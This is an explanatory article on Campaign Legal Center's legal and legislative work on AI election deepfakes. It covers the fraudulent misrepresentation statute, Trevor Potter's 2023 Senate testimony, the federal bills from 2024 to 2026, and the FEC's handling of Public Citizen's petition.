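# Campaign Legal Center's work on AI deepfakes and election law

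## Campaign Legal Center, Trevor Potter and the law on deceptive campaign ads

Campaign Legal Center (CLC) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit legal organization in Washington, DC, that works on campaign finance, voting rights, redistricting and government ethics. Since 2023 it has also worked on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio, images or video of people saying or doing things they never said or did. CLC wants lawmakers to ban the worst of this material and to require labels on other election ads that make significant use of AI. It has argued for these measures in Congress, before federal agencies, in state legislatures and in court. Most of its arguments predate generative AI and come from campaign finance law, the field in which CLC's founder, Trevor Potter, made his career.

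### CLC and its founder

Potter, a Republican, founded Campaign Legal Center (CLC) in 2002 to protect one law, the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act (BCRA), also called McCain–Feingold after its Senate sponsors. BCRA ended unlimited "soft money" gifts to the national parties and restricted corporate and union advertising close to elections. CLC says it was incorporated in January 2002, before BCRA became law that March, and that it started at the University of Utah with a large first grant from The Pew Charitable Trusts. Opponents sued almost at once, and CLC joined the legal team that defended the law in *McConnell v. FEC*. The Supreme Court upheld most of the act in December 2003.

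CLC still works much as it did in those years. It comments on agencies' draft rules, testifies before legislatures, helps write state and local bills, and files complaints with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law in civil cases. If the FEC doesn't act on a complaint, CLC may sue the agency, as it did in 2016 after the FEC refused to investigate donors who had used personal companies to give anonymously to super PACs. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. CLC also files amicus briefs, which are legal arguments submitted by someone who is not a party to the case. It is nonpartisan but takes a side on regulation. The Center for Public Integrity's *The players who have shaped campaign finance over the decades* calls it essentially a law firm that litigates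 for spending restrictions and for disclosure of contributions.

Potter worked on the subject as a regulator before he became an advocate. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s *Trevor Potter*, an official biography, he was a Justice Department attorney from 1982 to 1984 and then assistant general counsel at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, cable, satellite and telephone services. The Senate confirmed him to the FEC in November 1991. He was its vice chairman in 1993 and its chairman in 1994, and the FEC lists his service as ending in October 1995. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Trevor Potter*, he later advised the drafters of BCRA and was general counsel to John McCain's 2000 and 2008 presidential campaigns. Many Americans know him better as the lawyer who helped the comedian Stephen Colbert set up a super PAC on television.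 Potter was one of five witnesses at a Senate committee hearing on AI and elections in September 2023.

### The ban on speaking in an opponent's name

The federal rule that comes closest to covering deepfakes grew out of the 1972 presidential race. Richard Nixon's campaign ran fake ads supporting the Cuban government that appeared to come from Edmund Muskie, a Democratic rival. The Cyberlaw Clinic and Election Law Clinic at Harvard Law School (2023) trace the rule to those ads, noting that Senator Birch Bayh cited Nixon's tactics when he introduced it in 1974. Congress enacted it that October as a section of the federal criminal code, according to the notes in OpenJurist's *612 to 617. Repealed*, and in 1976 moved it into the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main campaign finance statute. It is now 52 U.S.C. § 30124, *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (United States Code,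 2021).

Subsection (a) has four elements, and a violation needs all of them:

1. The offender is a candidate for federal office, or an employee or agent of one.
2. The offender fraudulently misrepresents himself, or a committee or organization under his control, as speaking, writing or otherwise acting for someone else.
3. That someone else is another candidate, a political party, or an employee or agent of either.
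4. The false message concerns a matter "which is damaging" to that other candidate or party.

It is also an offence to willfully and knowingly join such a scheme. The Federal Election Commission reads "damaging" as a test of purpose, not of whether votes were actually lost. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) restates the agency's 2002 definition, under which the communication must be intended to suppress votes for the candidate or party whose name the offender has used.

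In one enforcement case, from a 2000 congressional race in California, the campaign of Republican Matta Tuchman mailed a letter criticizing her Democratic opponent. The letter carried the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of its real source was a line in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law.

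Subsection (b) applies to any person, candidate or not, and has no "damaging" element, but it covers only people who falsely claim to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. Congress added it in BCRA, the act CLC was founded to defend. In 2010, a federal court in Texas applied it to the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee" who had raised nearly $50,000 by posing as a representative of the Republican Party. Two FEC commissioners took the view in a 2021 statement that a fundraiser who is honest about who he is but misspends the money does not violate subsection (b).

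Outside the fundraising cases, § 30124 does not apply to super PACs, nonprofits or private citizens. It also does not cover fakes that hurt no particular candidate. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), another nonpartisan advocacy group, gave the FEC the example of a fake video in which an election administrator tells voters that any past criminal conviction bars them from voting for life. Such a video could keep many people from voting, but it would not be "damaging" to anyone in the statute's sense.

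In the remaining case, where a federal candidate puts out a deepfake of an opponent, lawyers disagree about the second element. CLC and Protect Democracy read the provision as barring a candidate from fraudulently making it appear that a rival is speaking, in order to damage the rival's chances. A deepfake fits that reading well. The Harvard clinics agree, and say that if a modern Nixon aide made an AI video of Muskie praising Cuba, only the technology would be different.

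The opposing view is that § 30124(a) concerns the source of a communication, not its contents. In its filing *REG 2023-02* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most regulation of political speech, gives an example of a violation in which Candidate Smith's campaign issues an ad that purports to come from Candidate Jones's campaign. If Smith instead runs an ad under his own name with a fabricated clip of Jones, the institute says, Smith may have defamed Jones, and Jones can sue, but Smith has not pretended to be Jones's campaign.

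The FEC's past decisions mostly favour this narrower view. Sean Cooksey, then the agency's Republican chairman, collected several of them in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* (2024). In one, a website attacked a candidate named Aanestad, and the FEC saw no violation because nothing on the site suggested that Aanestad was behind it. In another, a satirical mailer attributed invented statements to a candidate, but a disclaimer identified the real sender, and the agency found no fraud of the kind the statute requires. The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) likewise frames the legal question as whether someone fraudulently presents himself as acting for another candidate or party.

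The two readings lead to the same result for a fake Muskie video that hides its sponsor behind Muskie's name, but to different results if the video ends with "paid for by" Nixon's committee. CLC's reading is natural given what Congress was angry about in 1974, but the statute's wording ("misrepresent himself") and the FEC's precedents make it harder to win with. That was the main legal difficulty for the CLC-supported 2023 petition asking the FEC to apply § 30124 to AI.

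### Who paid, and who polices what

Federal law also helps voters judge an ad by requiring a disclaimer, a statement inside the ad itself such as the familiar "paid for by" line. Political committees must include one in their paid advertising, and outside groups must include one in ads that expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate or that solicit contributions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), an outside group must generally give contact information for whoever paid and state that no candidate authorized the ad. Radio and television ads must also include a spoken statement of who is responsible for the content. In their own broadcast ads, candidates must make that statement themselves, which is why American campaign commercials contain the sentence "I approve this message". BCRA introduced this "stand by your ad" rule.

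The FEC was slow to adapt these requirements to the internet. It did not publish a rule expressly covering paid messages on digital devices, apps and advertising platforms until December 2022, a delay that Potter (2023), in *Statement of Trevor Potter*, put at more than a decade. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* that the disclaimer rules apply whether or not the sponsor used AI. But the rules only require an ad to identify who paid for it, so an ad can comply with them while showing a scene that never happened. Worse, from CLC's point of view, an accurate disclaimer helps the sponsor if someone alleges fraud under § 30124, because it is good evidence that the sponsor was not posing as anyone else.

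Authority over deceptive campaign ads is split among federal agencies and the states. The FEC administers the campaign finance statute for federal elections, and the Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations, but neither has general authority over political lies. The FCC requires broadcasters to identify ad sponsors and keep public files on the political ads they run. It also polices abusive phone calls, but it does not regulate ads on social media or websites. States write the rules for their own elections, and their laws on defamation, voter suppression and impersonation can also apply in federal races.

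In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, which urged them to skip the presidential primary and save their vote for November. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against the political consultant behind the calls, and New Hampshire indicted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Campaign Legal Center's podcast episode *Navigating Election Facts in the AI Era*. A jury acquitted him of the state charges in 2025.

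### Why a label is easier to defend than a ban

Any new rule on deceptive campaign ads has to survive the First Amendment, which protects much false political speech. The Supreme Court protects such speech because of the harm that punishing it can do, not because lies are valuable in themselves. People who fear a penalty for getting a fact wrong will hold back true statements, and officials who decide which campaign claims are false will be ruling on their own critics. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court therefore required public officials suing for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and four justices wrote that falsity alone does not take speech outside the amendment. Parody depends on the same protection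 because it attributes invented words to real people.

A law that bans political speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses if a less restrictive measure would have worked. Disclosure and disclaimer rules face a more lenient test called exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important government interest. The test is more lenient because a disclaimer adds information to a message without removing it. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which allowed corporations to spend their own money on elections, eight of the nine justices voted to uphold the disclosure rules.

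Courts could still strike down some AI label requirements. The disclaimers the Court has upheld name a sponsor, whereas an AI label makes the sponsor say something unflattering about the ad. The Institute for Free Speech expects many speakers to think such a notice would detract from their message. A court may well consider how large the label is and which ads need it.

Section 30124 has been easier to defend constitutionally than a general ban on campaign lies would be, because it punishes only lies about who is speaking and leaves voters to judge the truth of everything else. A deepfake is hard to fit into this scheme because it is a false claim about what an opponent said, which the law mostly tolerates or leaves to defamation suits, but it is presented in what seems to be the opponent's own voice.

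### The voter's side of the First Amendment

In its 2023 filing with Protect Democracy, CLC argued that voters have a First Amendment interest in being able to assess the political messages they receive, and that nobody has an opposing right to deceive them on purpose. Case law supports the first claim. *McConnell* refers to the First Amendment interests of citizens who want to make informed political choices, and a federal appeals court wrote in *Human Life of Washington v. Brumsickle* (2010) that informing the electorate advances the amendment's democratic aims. This interest counts in the government's favor when a court decides whether a restriction is justified, but a voter could not enforce it against a lying campaign, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

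CLC had been defending disclosure for two decades. It coordinated amicus briefs in *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life* in 2007 and filed its own at every stage of *Citizens United*, in both cases to save the disclosure laws even if other limits fell. It also campaigned to put broadcasters' public files online. Until 2012, a citizen who wanted to know who was buying political time on a station had to visit its main studio during working hours and read the file on paper. CLC's reasoning was that people can judge how much to discount a message once they know whose it is. Potter applied this reasoning to AI in his Senate statement, saying that existing law makes candidates "stand by" their messages and that an AI disclaimer would make sponsors stand by their use of AI.

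The step is short for labels but longer for bans, and CLC has less authority to support it there. Its filing also cites *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) on the importance of informed choice among candidates, but in that passage the Court was explaining why political speech deserves the broadest protection, and it went on to strike down limits on campaign spending. Cooksey quotes the same part of *Buckley* against regulating AI. The filing supports its claim that there is no right to deceive voters with a *Slate* article by the election law scholar Richard Hasen and cites no judicial decision for it. Courts do treat fraud as unprotected, but typically fraud that gets the liar money or something else of value, and it is not obvious that a vote qualifies. CLC has stronger support on lies about when, where and how to vote, because the Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018)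 that a state may prohibit them.

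## Potter's 2023 Senate testimony and the federal bills CLC has backed

Potter testified for CLC on September 27, 2023, before the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election and campaign finance law. He asked Congress to ban the use of AI for electoral fraud, require labels on other campaign material made with AI, and broaden § 30124, the fraudulent misrepresentation law. CLC has since endorsed four bills that follow parts of this plan. The committee approved three of them in May 2024, but a Republican senator blocked two on the Senate floor, and the third never reached the floor. The fourth, the AI Ads Act of July 2026, would amend § 30124 as Potter recommended, in nearly the same words.

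### The hearing and Potter's examples

Five witnesses testified, according to the transcript of the Senate Rules Committee hearing *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). Amy Klobuchar, the Democratic chair, introduced Potter, Minnesota's secretary of state Steve Simon, and Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican, introduced two sceptics: Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who worked on technology policy at Utah State University, and Ari Cohn, a First Amendment lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. All five nodded when Klobuchar asked whether AI posed at least some risk of deceiving voters and whether voters needed guardrails against it.

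Most of the examples in Potter's written statement had already reached voters. A super PAC had used AI to imitate the voice of a candidate it opposed, reading aloud words he had posted on social media. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had released fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the federal infectious disease official. Shortly before Chicago's mayoral election, an anonymous account had posted a deepfake of candidate Paul Vallas in which he seemed to say that police once killed 17 or 18 people and no one minded. Thousands of people reportedly watched it before it came down.

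Potter also warned about microtargeting, which uses data about voters to show them different ads. He said that with AI, every person might see a slightly different, constantly adjusted version of an ad, and nobody would know what other voters were being told.

Federal law could not have dealt with all of these. The DeSantis images came from a federal candidate's campaign, so § 30124 at least arguably applied. That section did not apply to the super PAC, whose ad also used the candidate's real words. The Vallas video concerned a city election, which is outside federal campaign finance law, and its maker was unknown. Potter acknowledged that consultants had long practised microtargeting without AI, and none of his proposals would have restricted it.

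### Potter's three paths

Potter's first proposal was for the FEC to state in a regulation that § 30124 covers AI, as the advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned it to do, and for Congress then to broaden the statute in two ways the FEC had been requesting since 2004. The ban would apply to "all persons purporting to act on behalf of candidates" or of real or fictitious political committees, and it would no longer require the false message to be "damaging" to its victim.

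Even a wider § 30124 would cover only people who pretend to act for a candidate or a political group. Potter therefore proposed a separate ban on using AI to deceive voters or to disrupt the running of elections, which would cover a fake announcement about where to vote, for example. He was concerned about foreign governments as well as American campaigns, and cited reports that suspected Chinese operatives were already spreading AI-generated images to stir up conflict in the United States.

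Potter's third proposal was a disclaimer on election material that AI had created or materially altered. A basic version would just mention the use of AI, and a more detailed one might explain what the AI had been used to depict or imitate. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had just announced a similar rule for paid political ads. Potter thought the rule could not replace a law because it did not bind other platforms, apparently left out unpaid YouTube videos, and could change whenever the company liked.

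Potter offered three means of enforcement: the FEC's civil process, criminal penalties enforced by the Justice Department, and a right for candidates to sue in federal court. Only the right to sue is likely to work during a campaign. Potter called the FEC process "often gridlocked and slow", and complainants must normally wait 120 days before suing the agency for failing to act. A judge can order someone to take down a video much sooner. But a right to sue also gives candidates a way to harass their critics, an objection that opponents of the bills emphasized.

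### What Chilson and Cohn objected to

In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, Chilson (2023) described the production of an imaginary campaign ad. The account manager brainstorms with ChatGPT, the camera finds faces and corrects for its lens, software removes traffic noise and a passer-by, and another tool makes the actors appear to speak Hindi. Chilson argued that a lawyer could hardly ever certify such an ad as free of AI. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, a bill then before the Senate, would have required a label on online ads with any image or footage "generated in whole or in part" by AI. Cautious campaigns would have labelled every ad, so voters would have learned nothing from the label.

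Cohn (2023), in *AI and the Future of our Elections*, added that labeling every ad would help deceptive ones go unnoticed. This was a good objection to that bill. Klobuchar told Cohn that she appreciated the comments, and at the end of the hearing she called the question of which ads to label the most eye-opening part of the day.

Cohn made a more fundamental case against a ban. He separated lies about the voting process, such as a wrong election date, from lies about candidates and issues. The government can punish the first kind, he said, and existing laws do so regardless of the technology. But courts had struck down general bans on false campaign statements in Minnesota, Ohio and Massachusetts. In the Minnesota case, *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the state called it common sense that false political ads influence votes. The federal appeals court called this conjecture and held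 that it could not justify a restriction on core political speech. Courts would also require evidence to uphold a deepfake ban, and Cohn thought there was little, since deepfakes had played no meaningful part in the 2020 election.

CLC argued that nobody has a right to deceive voters on purpose. Cohn answered that fraud, in law, normally requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and that a ban without those elements covers much more than fraud.

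Senator Jeff Merkley asked Potter whether federal election law prohibits a distorted picture of an opponent. Potter said it does not, and that a false account of an opponent's position would probably be legal too. But he thought a candidate who used AI to fabricate both the image and the statement would violate existing law.

Cohn then raised two ads made without AI. In 2012 Mitt Romney's campaign cut lines from a speech by Barack Obama, so that he seemed to belittle business owners' work. In 2020 Joe Biden's campaign faced accusations of cutting a Trump speech to make it sound as if Trump had called COVID-19 a hoax. Potter was willing to leave such ads alone, because the men had said those words and their opponents were interpreting or misinterpreting them. He drew the line "where you are creating words they did not say". This rule is fairly clear and narrower than much of what Cohn was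 attacking, but it is hard to apply to Potter's own super PAC example, in which the words were real and only the speech was invented.

The witnesses also disagreed about whether rebuttal is enough. Potter said people trust what they have seen, so a candidate who denies a convincing recording starts at a disadvantage. Merkley cited a 2020 study in which 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible, and Wiley cited RAND research in which between a third and a half of participants thought a deepfake was accurate. Cohn pointed to a 2021 study of a fake Elizabeth Warren video, which found that deepfakes were no more persuasive than other manipulated media. These findings are compatible, because deepfakes could fool many people without fooling more than other manipulated media do. None of the studies cited at the hearing showed that deepfakes change votes.

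### The three bills of 2024

On May 13, 2024, two days before the committee was due to vote, Campaign Legal Center (2024) sent it a letter signed by Potter that endorsed three bills. The letter also cited a University of Maryland survey in which 84 percent of registered voters favoured banning deepfakes in political ads and 83 percent favoured clear labels on them.

The ban was S. 2770, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023). Klobuchar had introduced it two weeks before the hearing with the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, among others. It would forbid anyone to knowingly distribute "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate in order to influence an election or raise money. The material must appear authentic, and it must pass one of two tests:

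- A reasonable person would get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the unaltered original.
- A reasonable person would believe that it accurately shows someone's appearance, speech or conduct when it does not.

The bill exempts satire, parody, and news coverage that warns its audience about the material. A candidate shown in a deepfake could ask a court to stop its distribution and could sue for damages, but would have to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

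The first test seems to go further than Potter did at the hearing. Cohn thought it would cover the Romney edit if someone had made it with AI, although Potter had called that sort of thing "defensible, permissible political speech". In its letter, CLC nevertheless described the bill as narrowly tailored to the most pernicious uses of AI. CLC also referred to "political ads", but the bill covers any knowing distribution for the stated purposes, paid or unpaid. Cohn complained that it would apply to a video sent to one relative, and even years before an election. The bill would also leave an identical fake legal if someone had made it without AI.

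In another respect, the bill is too narrow for CLC's purposes. It covers media about federal candidates, so it would not usually apply to a deepfake of a county election official giving out the wrong polling place. Potter had asked for a ban on this kind of deception, and Cohn agreed that the government may punish it. The main ban CLC endorsed therefore left out the deepfakes that the government has the strongest constitutional grounds to punish.

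The committee did remove one provision that both sceptics had attacked, which would have automatically made any violation defamation. State law governs defamation, and Cohn pointed out that the clause would have made even a flattering fake defamatory. The amended bill kept the ban broad in both the period and the audience it covered.

Klobuchar and the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski sponsored the second bill, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (S. 3875), which shows the influence of the hearing more clearly. It would require a label only on paid political communications with images, audio or video that generative AI had created or materially altered. Cropping, colour editing and cosmetic adjustments would not count unless they changed a reasonable person's basic understanding. The FEC could fine a violator up to $50,000 for each communication, and a complainant could sue the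 agency for inaction after 45 days instead of 120.

S. 3897, the U.S. Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024), would require the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports state and local election offices, to write voluntary guidelines on AI. It would not regulate anyone. The committee added a study of how AI had affected the 2024 federal elections, due by November 2025.

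Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, opposed all three. In their letter for the group, Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024), in *Testimony*, warned that S. 2770 might apply to a fundraising email with the candidate's wrinkles removed. That is hard to square with the words "materially" and "fundamentally", though a nervous campaign lawyer might still worry about it. Their stronger argument was that politicians could use the new right to sue against bloggers and ordinary social media users, who would have to pay for a defence even if they won. (The bill allows courts to award attorney's fees in damages cases, but Cohn noted that this does not extend to suits for an injunction.)

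Czerniawski and Blackburn objected that under S. 3875, the disclaimers in a ten-second ad might take as long as the message. The bill's model audio statement lasts at least four seconds, on top of the existing "paid for by" notice. They also criticized a clause that would treat failure to answer the FEC in time as an admission of the facts alleged in the complaint. They thought S. 3897 duplicated guidance that the Election Assistance Commission was already producing.

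### The votes and the floor

The committee approved the ban and the label bill by 9–2 party-line votes on May 15, 2024, and the guidelines bill by 11–0, according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024). All three had Republican sponsors, but none of the Republicans named in CLC's letter sat on the committee. Fischer said the ban and the label bill would regulate speech well beyond deepfakes and take over a matter that belongs to the states. The objection about the states is weaker than the one about speech, since both bills concern federal candidates.

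Klobuchar tried to pass the two bills on July 31 by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a recorded vote but that any senator can block. She cited endorsements from Potter, OpenAI and Microsoft. Fischer objected to both bills, calling the ban overly broad and vague and the label bill a recycled version of earlier Democratic proposals on political advertising (Congressional Record, 2024).

Elon Musk had just posted a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and Klobuchar said that it would escape the ban as parody but should carry a disclaimer. But the committee had amended S. 3875, the label bill, to apply only when someone spends money to finance a communication, so it probably would not have required a label on an ordinary unpaid post.

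The guidelines bill got no further than the Senate calendar, according to Bill Sponsor's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act*, although nobody on the committee voted against it. All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The AI Ads Act of 2026

Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, announced the AI Ads Act on July 27, 2026. Schiff first introduced it in the previous Congress, when he was in the House. CLC supports the bill, as do Public Citizen, Common Cause, Protect Democracy and the watchdog group CREW. *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, lists three changes to § 30124. The first would expressly extend it to content generated wholly or partly by AI. The other two, which Potter had taken from the FEC's recommendations in 2023, would extend the ban to "all persons" who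 purport to act for a candidate or political group and remove the "damaging" requirement.

These last two changes would apply to fakes of every kind, which largely answers Chilson's complaint that Congress was singling out a tool. The bill also keeps the fraud requirement, which S. 2770 lacks. Dropping "damaging" would make § 30124 easier to enforce and extend it to flattering fakes, but it would also make the section harder to defend constitutionally, because the government would have more trouble identifying who had been hurt. As Cohn explained to the committee, the justices in *Alvarez* accepted existing bans on lying partly because those bans were tied to specific harms to identifiable victims.

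The bill also might not settle the old dispute over ads that name their real sponsor, although its new language on AI would help CLC's side. Schiff wants to stop ads that use candidates' voices or likenesses to misrepresent their positions, but the ban would still depend on whether someone purports to act for another.

The Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) is S. 5135, and the House's *AI Ads Act* (2026) followed on July 30 as H.R. 9985. Sponsors have revived the older proposals too. The ban returned in March 2025 as S. 1213, which The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* lists as introduced but not passed by either chamber. Klobuchar and Collins reintroduced the guidelines bill that July as S. 2346, the Senate's *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2025). Representative Joseph Morelle has sponsored a label bill, the House's *AI Transparency in Elections Act*. None of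 these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

Potter told the Senate that nobody could say for certain how such ads might affect a particular election. CLC was more urgent in its 2024 letter, saying that Congress had to pass the three bills before the next election. Congress did not pass them, and later research mostly suggests that people had overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections.

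In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that *Wired* had collected from around the world. Half involved no intent to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. This fits Chilson's testimony that misinformation is easy to make but hard to distribute. However, a collection of known cases cannot measure the effect of deepfakes on votes, and it misses what Simon called the liar's dividend, where people dismiss a true recording because they know fakes exist. The official study in S. 3897 might have given a fuller account of the American elections.

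CLC has better examples from the 2026 midterms. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. Schiff said in July that fraudulent AI ads had "already proliferated in races across the country", and Public Citizen's Craig Holman called them a serious problem at every level of government. Both were promoting a bill, and neither offered evidence that the ads had changed a result. But it is harder to argue that the problem is speculative when a national party committee has used a deepfake.

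The Talarico ad also shows why the "all persons" change matters, because even on CLC's reading, § 30124(a) does not cover a party committee acting on its own. The AI Ads Act would remove that limit. S. 2770 would go further and let a candidate in Talarico's position ask a judge to stop the ad if a reasonable viewer would think it was real.

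## CLC's filings with the FEC and the FCC

In October 2023, CLC asked the FEC for a rule confirming that § 30124 covers AI deepfakes. In September 2024, it supported an FCC proposal to make broadcasters announce the use of AI in political ads. Neither agency appears to have adopted the rule CLC wanted. The FEC issued non-binding guidance that did not resolve the main dispute over § 30124, and in April 2025 it lost the four-member quorum it needs to enforce the law. The FCC's proposal stalled, and a commissioner who had voted against it became chairman in January 2025.

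### Public Citizen's petition

The FEC took up the question because Public Citizen filed a petition for rulemaking, a formal request that an agency write or change a regulation. The group's first attempt failed on June 22, 2023, when the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite public comment. Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, said the agency had jurisdiction only over campaigns that pose as acting for another candidate or party (Gersony, 2023, *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*). One of the Democrats also had doubts about the agency's authority. Commissioners also complained that the petition had not named the regulation Public Citizen wanted to change.

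Public Citizen petitioned again on July 13 and named the regulation, which largely repeats § 30124. Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) asked the FEC to state that the law's penalties apply when candidates or their agents fraudulently misrepresent a rival through deliberately false AI content. A candidate could avoid the penalties with a clear and conspicuous notice that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real. The penalties also would not apply to parody, because it does not aim to deceive. This time the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment and received more than 2,000 responses.

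The petition's legal argument depends on the word "for". Public Citizen reasoned that a candidate who attributes invented words to a rival is speaking "for" that rival and hiding the real speaker's identity. In a later comment, Public Citizen (2023) tested this reading against four factors from a 2018 statement by Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner: a false identity for the speaker, no adequate disclosure, content that a reasonable person would believe, and an intent to deceive.

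Disclosure is the difficult factor, because Goodman treated an accurate "paid for by" line as strong evidence against fraud but accepted that the rest of a message can negate its disclosure. Public Citizen gave the example of a leaflet in which Candidate Jones says that Candidate Smith believes the sun revolves around the earth. Voters can see from Jones's name on the leaflet who is making the claim. If Jones instead posts a deepfake of Smith saying it, voters know who posted the video but still think they have heard Smith.

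This is the best answer to the argument that a candidate who signs an ad cannot be impersonating anyone, but it doesn't settle the matter. The voters in the example are wrong about what Smith said, while in past cases the FEC has mostly considered whether voters were wrong about who sent the message.

### What CLC and Protect Democracy argued

CLC and Protect Democracy filed their joint comment on October 16, 2023. They argued that § 30124(a) covers fraud committed with any tool, whether AI, Photoshop or a voice actor. That is hard to dispute, but it also gave the FEC a reason not to act, because the agency can say that a statute covering every tool needs no special rule for one of them.

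CLC argued for a rule anyway, saying that campaigns deserve to know what the law forbids before anyone punishes them. In support, CLC and Protect Democracy quoted the Republican commissioners. In a case unrelated to AI, involving Representative Andrew Garbarino, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trey Trainor had written that people are entitled to fair notice of the limits "prior to civil enforcement—not after". In another case, the same three had refused to use enforcement for "after-the-fact rulemaking".

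In the comment, CLC also suggested a safe harbour for ads with a clear and conspicuous notice that AI had generated the content and that it did not show real events. CLC conceded that some uses of AI in campaigns may be harmless or even beneficial, and that a complete ban would exceed the FEC's authority and probably violate the Constitution. The safe harbour would have made the proposed ban work much like a labelling rule, since a candidate could have published almost any deepfake with a prominent enough label.

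CLC was less thorough on the most important point. Section 30124(a) forbids a candidate to misrepresent *himself* as speaking for a rival. CLC's comment proposed a rule against content that misrepresents "what another candidate says or does", which would cover any convincing and damaging deepfake of an opponent, even if the sponsor had put its name on it. CLC mostly treated the two kinds of misrepresentation as equivalent, while Public Citizen at least offered reasoning to connect them.

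CLC acknowledged that the FEC could not act against super PACs and other outside groups, or against fakes that damage no candidate, because the statute excludes them. It called these exclusions "unacceptably large gaps" that only Congress could fill, but wanted the FEC to act on the cases within its authority in the meantime.

### Four deepfakes under § 30124(a)

Three real ads and the hypothetical video from CLC's comment show how far such a rule could have gone.

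| Deepfake | Is the maker a candidate or a candidate's agent? | Does the maker pose as another candidate or party? | Is it damaging to that candidate or party? | Does § 30124(a) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSantis campaign's images of Trump hugging Fauci | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Disputed |
| Super PAC's clone of a candidate's voice | No | Disputed | Probably | No |
| Party committee's deepfake of James Talarico | No | Disputed | Probably | No |
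| Fake election official misinforming voters | Depends on who made it | No | No | No |

Of the four, only the Fauci images might have fallen under the FEC's authority. The Republican National Committee told the agency that § 30124 prohibits impersonation, not deception in general. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), the images were lawful on this reading as long as the DeSantis campaign did not impersonate Trump or claim to act for his campaign. On Public Citizen's reading, the statute covers images that show a candidate doing something he did not do, because its text includes "otherwise acting for" as well as "speaking".

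The images are a poor test case for CLC's side, because acting "for" someone usually means representing him, and a campaign that publishes a picture of Trump hugging a man does not obviously claim to represent Trump. A fake recording of a speech would be a better case. When the FEC explained its regulation in 2002, it gave the example of a candidate who sends out letters with damaging statements and "fraudulently attributes them to the opponent". Cooksey quotes this passage in a footnote to his statement against the petition. A deepfake speech also attributes damaging words to an opponent, although the letters in the example would presumably also have appeared to be sent by the opponent.

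The Institute for Free Speech also doubted that the FEC could find the hug "damaging", since that depends on what viewers think of Fauci. This objection is less convincing, because the FEC asks whether the maker intended to take votes from the victim, which is not hard to infer when a rival campaign publishes the images during a primary.

CLC, Public Citizen and Cooksey all accepted that § 30124(a) does not cover the super PAC's voice clone, because it does not apply to outside groups, however deceptive their ads. Subsection (b) could apply if the group posed as the candidate to raise money.

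The Talarico ad, which the National Republican Senatorial Committee released online in March 2026, fails for the same reason, unless the committee was acting as a candidate's agent. The ad runs for nearly a minute and a half and shows an AI-generated Talarico reading his old tweets. A small watermark discloses the use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). If Talarico's opponent had released the same video, the FEC would have had to decide whether the watermark was "clear and conspicuous" enough for CLC's proposed safe harbour.

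Section 30124(a) would not prohibit even a candidate from making the video of a fake election official giving false information about voting, because the official is neither a rival candidate nor a party. Other laws against deceiving voters might apply, but the FEC does not administer them.

So the requested rule would have covered a small part of the problem. Public Citizen admitted this, but pointed out that many of the early abuses in the 2024 campaign had come from candidates and their agents.

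### The FEC's answer in September 2024

The FEC rejected the petition on September 19, 2024. The commissioners voted 3–1, with two abstentions, against starting a rulemaking, and then approved a notice closing the matter and a separate interpretive rule by 5–1, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024). The FEC said in its notice that § 30124 is technology neutral and that the commission would apply it to specific technologies case by case.

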